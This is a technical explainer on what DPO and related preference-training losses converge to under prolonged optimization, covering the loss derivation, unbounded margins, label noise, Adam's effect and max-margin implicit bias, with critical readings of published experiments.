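# What preference-trained language models converge to under prolonged optimization

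## Preference training and the question of its long-run limit

Developers first train a large language model to predict text and then to follow instructions. They then use preference fine-tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair judged better. This raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places this stage between instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to Lambert, it mainly changes style, tone and format, with a smaller gain in capability.

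The two best-known procedures differ in how they use the judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs with a logistic loss. Lambert judges that DPO's final quality is slightly lower than reinforcement learning's, but that it is still widely used because it is much simpler.

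Preference training runs are usually short, often no more than a few passes over the data, but much of the theory concerns what happens if training continues indefinitely. The logistic loss is always positive and approaches zero only as the model separates the better answer from the worse one ever more widely, so on data the model can fit perfectly, further training can always reduce it. Four predictions seem to follow: the separation between the answers grows without limit, the model's output becomes almost deterministic, the better answer becomes less probable along with the worse one, and the model becomes overconfident. Testing these predictions on real models takes care because they concern different quantities and "converges to" has more than one meaning.

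### How a language model assigns probability to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Finite logits never produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A model can get arbitrarily close to certainty, but only by driving some logit difference toward infinity.

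The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, each conditional on the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

The policy, written π, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give a response with probability 0.36. At 0.8 per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Practitioners therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, about −44.6 for the 200-token answer. Because any particular long answer has a tiny probability from the start, a further fall does not necessarily have a visible effect on what the model writes.

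A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The two responses may come from the model in training, with human or AI raters comparing them, or from a fixed dataset. Many current datasets are synthetic. Lambert reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. The labels then depend only on which model wrote each response, so there is no disagreement between raters, and this matters for the long-run limit.

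### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Both procedures start from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that y₁ wins against y₂ to

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means a win probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 means 0.95. Certainty requires an infinite difference.

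RLHF estimates the scores from the pairs by maximum likelihood and then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the expectation over responses that the policy itself generates. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for departing from the reference policy π_ref, which stays fixed and which, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note, is in practice the instruction-tuned model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses from π; it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient beta (β) sets the price of departure.

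This problem has an exact solution. Write both terms under one expectation and define the normalizing sum

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), where

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimal policy. It is the reference probability times the exponential of reward over beta, normalized. For example, suppose three responses have reference probabilities 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 and rewards 1, 0 and 0, and beta is 1. Their optimal probabilities are 0.64, 0.12 and 0.24. The optimal policy favours the first response without eliminating the others, and every response with a finite reward keeps some probability.

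One cannot compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every possible response; with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of length 100 alone. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is beta times the margin m:

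m = log[π(y_c | x) / π(y_r | x)] − log[π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)]

The margin is thus the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and the rejected response, less the gap that already existed under the reference policy. It is zero when training starts from the reference policy. Putting the trained policy in the place of π_opt and taking the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability gives the DPO loss for one pair:

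L = −log σ(βm) = log(1 + exp(−βm))

Its gradient with respect to the parameters θ is

∇L = −β · σ(−βm) · [∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)]

A step against this gradient moves the model in the direction that widens the log-probability gap. The factor σ(−βm) scales the step, and it shrinks quickly as the margin m grows but never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 30 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 100.

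RLHF and DPO differ here, although DPO is derived from RLHF. In RLHF, the reward is given, and if it is finite, the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy a finite distance from the reference. DPO infers a reward from the preference pairs, and if each pair has a single label, the likelihood is highest when the reward difference is infinite. In that case, beta cannot keep the policy near the reference. According to Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, beta can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot prevent the policy from converging to it.

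### Why the chosen response can lose probability

The DPO loss contains the two responses' probabilities only as a ratio. Nothing in it fixes their level. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, with the same reference probabilities as before, and compare three policies at beta = 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 |
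| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2.30 | 0.585 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 2.30 | 0.585 |
| Policy C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 2.30 | 0.585 |

All three trained policies make the chosen response 20 times as likely as the rejected one, compared with twice as likely under the reference, so they have the same margin, log 10, and the same loss. Policy A is the result a developer would hope for. The chosen response loses half its probability under Policy B and almost all of it under Policy C, in both cases to a third response that raters never compared with anything. This does little harm if the third response is a good paraphrase of the chosen one, but if it means the opposite, training has made the model worse while lowering the loss.

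In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Researchers often observe this. According to Lambert, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses usually both fall, with the rejected response's falling further.

The table shows only what the loss allows. Whether training takes that route depends on how the parameters produce the probabilities. If each of the three responses had its own logit, gradient descent would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. Starting from the reference, that path reaches a margin of 2.30 at probabilities of about 0.73, 0.04 and 0.23, and the chosen response's probability rises at every step. In a language model, all responses share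 parameters. A change that lowers the rejected response's probability can also lower that of a similar chosen response, or raise that of a third response, so training is not guaranteed to follow the same path.

### What "converges to" can mean

The policies that minimize the DPO loss, regardless of how training might reach them, depend on the data, so a claim about "the DPO optimum" is incomplete unless it specifies the data. In the three-response example, the loss tends to zero whenever the probability of the rejected response goes to zero and the chosen one keeps any fixed positive probability, whether 100 percent or 1 percent, so the set of minimizers is very large. Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this for datasets in which no response occurs in more than one pair. Richer data shrink the set. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the DPO problem has exactly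 one optimum when the preference probabilities between all responses are known and the sampling of pairs covers every response.

An optimizer's tendency to approach one particular solution among many with equally low loss, if it runs forever, is called its implicit bias. In the example with separate logits, plain gradient descent approaches the policy with all probability on the chosen response, although countless other policies have an equally low limiting loss. The standard result comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. It concerns linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some setting of the parameters classifies without error. No finite parameters minimize the logistic loss there, so the parameters grow forever, while their direction slowly converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin in the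 dataset. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the result to DPO, assuming that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting parameters.

That assumption may fail over a long run, since the parameters move ever further from their starting values. The optimizer also matters. Developers mostly train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, or with a close variant. On separable data, full-batch Adam and gradient descent approach maximum-margin solutions under different measures of length. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that on one structured family of datasets, Adam approaches the gradient-descent solution when it processes examples one at a time. The limit for a language model is probably at least as sensitive to the details of training.

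People can only download and measure the model as it was when training stopped, though. *OLMo* (2024), the technical report on an open language model, describes a DPO stage of three epochs (passes over the data), with beta at 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that then fell linearly to zero. Such a schedule stops the margin from changing, even if a further change would lower the loss. Developers also have practical reasons to stop early. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a successor model, reports that performance on different kinds of task peaked at different amounts of preference training and that further optimization hurt.

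A preference-trained model can be far from any minimizer of its objective when training stops. Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the model assigns the better response a higher likelihood. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading preference-tuned models of the time scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets, where random guessing would score 50 percent. Perfectly optimizing the DPO or RLHF objective would have given much higher accuracy. Measurements of a published model are therefore weak evidence for or against claims about the long-run limit, unless we know something about how far its training went.

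### Measuring variety and confidence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ_y π(y | x) log π(y | x)

Entropy is zero when one response has all the probability and reaches log n when n responses are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the reference policy in the table has an entropy of 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three responses. Policies A, B and C have entropies of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.11. Policy C has the lowest entropy but gives the chosen response almost no probability, so low entropy does not show which response has become most likely. Computing the sum over all responses is infeasible for real models, so researchers estimate it from samples, compute the entropy of single next-token distributions, or count how many different answers a model gives. These measures may not rise and fall together.

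Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies: of the answers to which a model gives 80 percent, about 80 percent should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences with weights in proportion to the number of answers:

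ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If it gets 45 of the 60 right and 24 of the 40, the first bin is off by 0.15 and the second by nothing, and the expected calibration error is 0.09. Because the error uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which requires comparing average confidence with accuracy. It also does not measure knowledge, since a model that is right half the time and always reports 50 percent confidence has an error of zero.

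### The predictions and what would count against them

Of the predictions about the long-run limit, unbounded margins follow most directly from the mathematics. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) shows that, for a single pair, the margin under DPO grows without bound, though only as the logarithm of training time. Its definition of the margin omits the reference term, which is constant for a given pair and does not affect the growth. The paper also shows that the margin stays finite if a fraction of the labels in the data are reversed, or if a squared-error loss with a fixed target replaces the logistic loss. A margin that levels off on clean, separable pairs under the logistic loss, while the learning rate is still well above zero, would count against the prediction. Logarithmic growth looks flat on a linear time axis, so an apparent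 plateau should also appear on a logarithmic one.

The prediction that outputs become nearly deterministic means that entropy falls toward zero as training continues. Growing margins don't imply this. For example, a policy that splits its probability evenly between the chosen response and a third one, leaving zero for the rejected response, has an infinite margin but an entropy of log 2. If entropy settled at a clearly positive value while margins kept rising, that would refute the prediction about entropy but not the one about margins. The entropy prediction would also be much less interesting if most of the fall in variety happened before preference training.

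The average log-probability of the chosen responses, tracked over the whole run, tests the prediction that both the chosen and rejected responses lose probability. The prediction fails if that average is at or above its starting value late in training, even if it dipped earlier. This prediction and the one about deterministic outputs can both hold only if the lost probability concentrates on some other response. If it spreads over many responses, the policy becomes more varied as it moves away from its training data.

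Overconfidence is the prediction least closely tied to the theory. Growing margins directly increase σ(βm), the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one, which goes to 1 no matter how often human raters would disagree. They affect the probability that a model gives to an answer on a factual test only through parameters that the two tasks share. Average confidence that rises further above accuracy as preference training continues would support the prediction. Confidence that keeps pace with accuracy would count against it, as would a calibration error that grows because the model has become underconfident.

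## One preference pair: how fast the margin grows

When a prompt has only two possible responses, one chosen and one rejected, the equation that governs DPO training has an exact solution. Xu and colleagues derive it, do the same for other preference losses, and compare the results with training runs on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The runs support the prediction that margins have no upper limit on clean data, but not the predicted speed of growth.

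### The equation and its solution

Give the two responses their own logits, z_c and z_r. The margin m then differs from z_c − z_r only by the constant reference term. Gradient descent on the DPO loss with learning rate η raises z_c by ηβσ(−βm) at each step and lowers z_r by the same amount, so the margin grows by 2ηβσ(−βm). For small steps we can treat training as continuous. If time t is 2η times the number of steps, then

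dm/dt = βσ(−βm) = β / (1 + exp(βm))

The right-hand side is always positive, so the margin never comes to rest. To find its path, substitute u = exp(βm), which gives

du/dt = β²u / (1 + u)

Collecting the terms in u on one side and integrating yields

u + log u = β²t + 1

The constant is 1 because training starts at the reference policy, where m = 0 and u = 1. Once t is large, log u is negligible beside u, so u is close to β²t and

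m ≈ (1/β) log(β²t)

For β = 0.1 the values are:

| Time t | Exact margin | (1/β) log(β²t) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 46.1 | 0.0103 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 0.0001 |

Early in training, while βm is small, σ(−βm) stays near one half and the margin rises almost in a straight line with slope β/2. The curve bends when the margin reaches roughly 1/β, and eventually each tenfold increase in training time adds 10 log 10, or about 23, to the margin.

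A smaller β thus slows the margin's early growth but increases the coefficient on the logarithm, so for a fixed amount of training the margin should be largest at some intermediate β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found this pattern when training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by plain stochastic gradient descent. The mean margin on held-out pairs was 16 at β = 0.0005, 152 at β = 0.0025, 22 at β = 0.075 and 12 at β = 0.3. Kruzhilov's explanation is that a pair's margin m effectively stops growing once βσ(−βm) falls below some tolerance δ, which happens at m = (1/β) log(β/δ − 1). On this account, the margin plateaus because training is finite, not because it has reached an equilibrium. The tolerance comes from the same experiments it is used to explain, so the agreement is only a consistency check.

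Supervised training also makes the margin grow without bound. When there are only two possible responses, training on the chosen one minimizes −log π(y_c | x), which equals log(1 + exp(−(z_c − z_r))). This is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference term, so the log-probability gap again grows like log t. For DPO at β = 0.1, the coefficient on log t is ten times as large.

### A squared loss has a finite target

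Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO intended for nearly deterministic preferences, replaces the logistic loss with a square:

L = (m − 1/(2τ))²

The coefficient τ sets the strength of regularization. The loss is zero at a margin of 1/(2τ) and rises on both sides, so a margin that overshoots comes back down. Xu and colleagues solve the equation for this loss multiplied by τ²:

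dm/dt = τ − 2τ²m

m(t) = (1/(2τ)) · (1 − exp(−2τ²t))

With τ = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. The margin is 3.2 at t = 50 and 4.3 at t = 100, and by t = 1,000 it is indistinguishable from 5. DPO's margin is 4.4 at t = 100, so the two losses can look alike after a short run, even though IPO's margin will soon level off while DPO's keeps growing. Removing the factor τ² from the IPO loss makes the margin approach the same target 100 times as fast.

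### Flipped labels

Now suppose that a fraction ε of the labels on the pair are wrong. A flipped label has the loss log(1 + exp(βm)), which pushes the margin down. Averaging over correct and flipped labels gives

dm/dt = (1 − ε)βσ(−βm) − εβσ(βm) = β[1 − ε − σ(βm)]

The right-hand side is zero when σ(βm) = 1 − ε, which means

m* = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε)

The margin grows below m* and shrinks above it, so m* is a stable fixed point. Training settles where σ(βm), the modelled probability that the chosen response wins, equals the share of labels in its favour. At β = 0.1, m* is 46.0 with 1 percent of labels flipped, 29.4 with 5 percent, 22.0 with 10 percent and 13.9 with 20 percent.

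Xu and colleagues call this a phase transition, because any positive ε turns an infinite limit into a finite one. But for small ε, the limit can be too distant to matter. If one label in a million is wrong, the fixed point is 138, and even with no wrong labels the margin would take until t = 10⁸ to reach it. Until the margin gets close to 138, training looks like it would without the errors.

For IPO, label noise lowers the target margin from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, but doesn't change the rate at which the margin approaches its target. With τ = 0.1 and 10 percent of labels flipped, the target falls from 5 to 4.

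### A flip has to contradict another label

Xu and colleagues obtain the fixed point by averaging over the random flips, and describe the average as exact in the limit of a large sample. But an average over labels bounds the margin of a particular pair only if that pair has labels in both directions, as when ten raters compare the same two responses and split nine to one. Label smoothing has the same effect, because it modifies the loss to treat every pair as if a fraction ε of its labels pointed the other way. The equation above then holds exactly for each pair, without assumptions about how flips are distributed.

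Many preference datasets have only one label per pair. A flipped pair is then a pair whose two responses have swapped places, and nothing else in the dataset directly contradicts it. If the model has enough capacity to fit every label, right or wrong, the data are still separable. Each margin can grow without limit in the direction of its own label, so the margins of the flipped pairs go to minus infinity when measured in the correct direction. If every pair had its own logits, the average margin in the correct direction would be (1 − 2ε) times the clean margin. With 10 percent of labels flipped, this is about 55 at t = 100,000, compared with a fixed point of 22, and it keeps growing.

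The argument shows that fitting flipped preference labels lowers the loss, but not that a large language model would fit them. Early in training, a model may instead learn a rule that covers most pairs, such as preferring correct solutions. Flipped labels contradict such a rule even when they contradict no other label on the same pair. The averaged equation could then describe the first few passes over the data well and fail later, once the model begins to memorize exceptions.

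*ROPO* (2024), a paper on noise-robust preference training, cites studies that found 20 to 40 percent of preferences to be noisy, with both human and AI annotators. If all of this noise came from contradictory labels on the same pairs, margins at β = 0.1 would settle at about 14 for 20 percent noise and 4 for 40 percent. If it came from pairs with a single, wrong label, the margins might have no limit. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyze a finite number of training steps instead of the limit, because they consider this closer to practice.

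### Margins in training runs

Xu and colleagues run their main experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 competition mathematics problems, each with verified correct and incorrect solutions. They train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The optimizer is AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the learning rate rises for 50 steps, then declines along a cosine curve. Each step uses four examples. Beta is 0.1 for DPO, and τ is 0.1 for IPO, which gives IPO a target of 5.

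The DPO margin reached 1,540 at step 2,000, while the IPO margin oscillated near 5. (An appendix table lists the DPO value under step 3,000.) If the rejected solution has 500 tokens, making each of them about 20 times less likely is enough to produce a DPO margin this large.

The contrast recurred in six other models:

| Model | Final DPO margin | Final IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
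| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |

The contrast also held across random seeds, but the size of the DPO margin varied widely. In four runs on the main model, it was 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 at step 1,000, while the IPO margins in the corresponding runs were between 4.9 and 7.1. One would expect this if IPO has a fixed point and DPO does not, because differences in speed persist in a margin that keeps growing but stop mattering once a margin settles.

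DPO's final margin fell from 1,041 with no labels flipped to 114 with 5 percent flipped, 97 with 10 percent and 64 with 20 percent. On three larger or different datasets, flipping 10 percent of labels reduced the margin from 465 to 44 (the full set of mathematics problems), from 257 to 41 (GSM8K, grade-school word problems) and from 160 to 46 (MBPP, short programming tasks).

These runs were short. With one pair per problem, 1,000 steps make eight passes over the 500 problems, and 3,000 steps make about one pass over the full mathematics set. In a single pass, the model trains on each wrong label once and has little opportunity to memorize it. The results therefore support the averaged equation where it is most plausible, but they don't show what would happen after hundreds of passes. Tracking the flipped pairs separately in a long run would settle this, since their margins in the correct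 direction should fall far below zero if the model fits the wrong labels.

One exception is a dataset of 30 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, on which the DPO margin was only 15 after 3,000 steps, even though this is about 400 passes over the data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to solve the problems. That would explain why the model fails to generate correct solutions, but it does not obviously explain why it fails to separate two solutions it is given.

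### The clean runs do not follow the fitted logarithm

None of these margins matches the formulas at the actual beta of 0.1. For an isolated pair, the equation would need t of about 10⁶⁹ to reach a margin of 1,540. Xu and colleagues therefore replace beta with an effective value, β_eff, to account for the fact that many pairs share the same parameters. They report fitting β_eff = β/4.4 to the clean run and then keeping it fixed for the noisy ones. This makes 1/β_eff equal to 44, and the fixed points become:

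| Labels flipped | Formula at β = 0.1 | Formula at β/4.4 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.4 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22.0 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 61 | 64 |

The agreement is good, with errors of at most 14 percent of the measured value. One coefficient describes three noise levels.

The same coefficient, 44, cannot describe the clean run, because it gives a gain of only 44 log 2,000, or about 334, between step 1 and step 2,000. To end at 1,540, the margin would have to be about 1,206 after the first step, when the learning rate had barely begun to rise. A logarithm that starts near zero at step 1 and reaches 1,540 at step 2,000 needs a coefficient of about 203, corresponding to β/20. The noisy fixed points would then be 597, 445 and 281, several times the measured margins. A coefficient of 44 also fits poorly with the difference between seeds. For two runs to have margins of 152 and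 2,219 at the same step, one would have to progress 10²⁰ times as fast as the other.

Xu and colleagues report that their curve fits the clean trajectory with an R² of 0.85. This is weak evidence that the trajectory is logarithmic, because fitting a logarithm with free slope and intercept to a straight line, sampled at evenly spaced times starting near zero, already gives an R² of 0.75.

A smaller experiment comes closer to the theoretical setting. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 20 pairs, with two responses per prompt. The margin was 11 at step 50 and 156 at step 300, so its growth averaged 0.22 per step over the first 50 steps and 0.58 per step after that. The initial rise in the learning rate may explain some of this acceleration. But logarithmic growth should have slowed sharply by step 300, because the factor σ(−βm) is below one in a million at a margin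 of 156. With more responses per prompt, a logarithm fitted better than a straight line in two cases and worse in one, but each case had only six measurements.

### Why the rate changes under Adam

The derivation was for plain gradient descent, whose steps shrink with the gradient. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If all gradients become 1,000 times smaller, the numerator and denominator shrink together and the step stays about the same size. For an isolated pair with two logits and a constant learning rate, the margin then grows linearly rather than logarithmically, as it does under gradient descent.

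Theory for linear classifiers supports this. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that when Adam trains on separable data, the logistic loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. When a loss of exp(−βm) falls exponentially, the margin m grows linearly. Their analysis leaves out a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, keep the constant and find two phases. While the gradients are large compared with the constant, Adam moves each parameter by an amount that hardly depends on the gradient's size. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, the steps become proportional to the gradient and the margin grows only logarithmically.

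For the two-logit example at β = 0.1, the gradient reaches 10⁻⁸ at a margin of about 161. In a real network the crossover depends on how strongly each parameter affects the margin, but a margin of 1,540 is far beyond it in any case. At that margin βm is 154, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds exp(−154) to zero, so the pair no longer contributes to its own training. Only very large steps, or updates from other pairs that share its parameters, can have raised the margin that far. Updates from other pairs can also lower a margin, which the equation for a single clean pair rules out. In a DPO run on the full mathematics set, the margins of 4 of 50 tracked pairs rose above 100 and later fell back below it.

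Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they cannot predict the rate in training steps under Adam. They argue that, for a single pair, Adam multiplies the right-hand side of the margin equation by a positive factor, which cannot create or remove a fixed point. A margin without a fixed point therefore keeps growing, and IPO's target stays in place. The factor can still change the speed by any amount, as in the straight line above. The argument also omits a condition that matters for finite runs, since growth is unbounded only if the sum of the factor over the whole run diverges. In a run whose learning rate ends at zero, that sum is always finite.

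### How well the finite targets hold

IPO's margins stayed small in every experiment, but they were often not close to the target. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and the final margin was 0.4 on the full mathematics set, 8.5 on GSM8K, 1.1 on MBPP and −0.3 on AIME. Xu and colleagues also varied τ:

| τ | Target 1/(2τ) | Measured IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| 0.02 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
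| 0.05 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

The measured margins roughly match the larger targets. At the smallest target, the margin is off by a factor of two, which Xu and colleagues attribute to measurement noise. The runs with flipped labels match their targets no better. Flipping ten percent of the labels should lower the target from 5 to 4, but the measured margin rose from 0.4 to 1.4 on the full mathematics set and fell from 8.5 to 7.1 on GSM8K.

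The largest discrepancy concerns label smoothing. SimPO is a preference loss without a reference policy that uses log-probabilities averaged over the tokens of each response. Adding label smoothing to it should create a fixed point at (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε), apart from a small constant offset. Xu and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 60,000 preference pairs, 5,000 steps and a single seed:

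| Smoothing ε | Formula at β = 0.1 | Final margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1,605 | 35 |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1,264 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 | 25 |

More smoothing gave a smaller margin each time, as the theory predicts. But Xu and colleagues put the margins at 25 to 35 times the formula's value, and their own figures give a range of 21 to 36. They attribute the gap to a smaller β_eff on this larger dataset and call this consistent with the trend in their other experiments. In those experiments, however, β_eff rose with dataset size, from β/4.4 with 500 examples to about β/1.9 at full scale. Units may explain part of the gap. SimPO's formula uses averages per token, so if the reported margins are sums over tokens, the two are not directly comparable.

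These final values also don't show that the margins had stopped growing. Xu and colleagues describe the margin of unsmoothed SimPO as passing 500 and still rising, yet two of the supposedly bounded runs ended above 1,200. A margin that started above its final level and fell back to it would be clearer evidence of a fixed point.

A finite target did not consistently improve the models, either. Across the smoothing levels, the best accuracy at ranking preference pairs was between 49 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, smoothing raised SimPO's scores on three models by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points but lowered DPO's on the same models by 1.0, 0.8 and 1.3 points.

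The distinction between losses with and without a finite target is much better supported than any particular number. It follows from the sign of the margin equation, which neither Adam nor a change of time scale affects for a single pair, and DPO margins exceeded IPO margins on every model and dataset. For noisy labels, the evidence for a limit is good over a few passes through the data, but beyond that the limit depends on whether the model memorizes the flipped labels. The logarithmic rate applies to gradient descent on an isolated pair. The Adam runs do not confirm it, and a developer cannot use it to predict the margin after a given number of steps.

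## Many pairs: GPT-2 trained for 1,000 epochs

With a single pair, training can only move the parameters in the direction that widens that pair's margin, though the speed can vary. In a real dataset, thousands of pairs share the same parameters, so a change that helps one pair may hurt another. For linear models trained on separable data, theory establishes that gradient descent makes the parameters grow forever in the direction that makes the smallest margin of any pair as large as possible. A policy that moves this way normally becomes deterministic, though not necessarily in favour of the chosen responses. Experiments with GPT-2, an early and small language model, agree with parts of this account but do not test its main prediction.

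### Where gradient descent goes on separable data

Describe each pair i by a vector x_i, and let w be the change in the parameters since training began. In a linear model, the loss is Σ log(1 + exp(−w·x_i)), and the data are separable if some w makes every product w·x_i positive. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step then follows

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

from any starting point. Here t is the number of steps and ŵ is the shortest vector for which ŵ·x_i is at least 1 for every i. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction: among all vectors of length 1, it makes the smallest of the products w·x_i as large as possible.

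The proof starts from the fact that, on separable data, no finite parameters make the gradient zero. Each example adds a positive multiple of x_i to the update, and every x_i has a positive dot product with the separating vector, so the sum of these terms cannot be zero. But gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient toward zero, which is possible only if every w·x_i goes to infinity.

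When w·x_i is large, example i has a weight of about exp(−w·x_i) in the update. If w is a length R times a unit vector u, an example with u·x = 1 has about exp(0.5R) times the weight of one with u·x = 1.5. That ratio is 2.7 at R = 2, 148 at R = 10 and 22,000 at R = 20. As R grows, only the examples with the smallest u·x still influence the update. These are called support vectors, or support pairs in preference data.

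Because updates accumulate, w becomes almost entirely a sum of positive multiples of support vectors. If the support vectors also tie for the smallest product with such a vector, it satisfies the optimality conditions of the maximum-margin problem, which has only one solution. The factor log t arises for the same reason as the logarithmic growth for a single pair.

A small example shows how slowly training turns toward this direction. Take two pairs with vectors (0, 1) and (1, 3). Both start with the same weight, so training first moves along their sum, (1, 4). The maximum-margin direction is (0, 1), and the pair (0, 1) is the only support pair because the other pair's product is three times as large. Solving the equations for very small steps shows that the first coordinate of w levels off near 0.24 while the second grows like log t, where t is now the learning rate times the number of steps.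 At t = 150, the second coordinate is 5, the support pair has about 28,000 times the weight of the other, and the first coordinate is still 5 percent of the second. That figure doesn't fall to 1 percent until t ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰.

In general, the distance from the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that with fixed steps, the direction converges no faster than 1/log t for losses with tails heavier than exponential, and that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction. With the exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks improves this rate to log t/√t.

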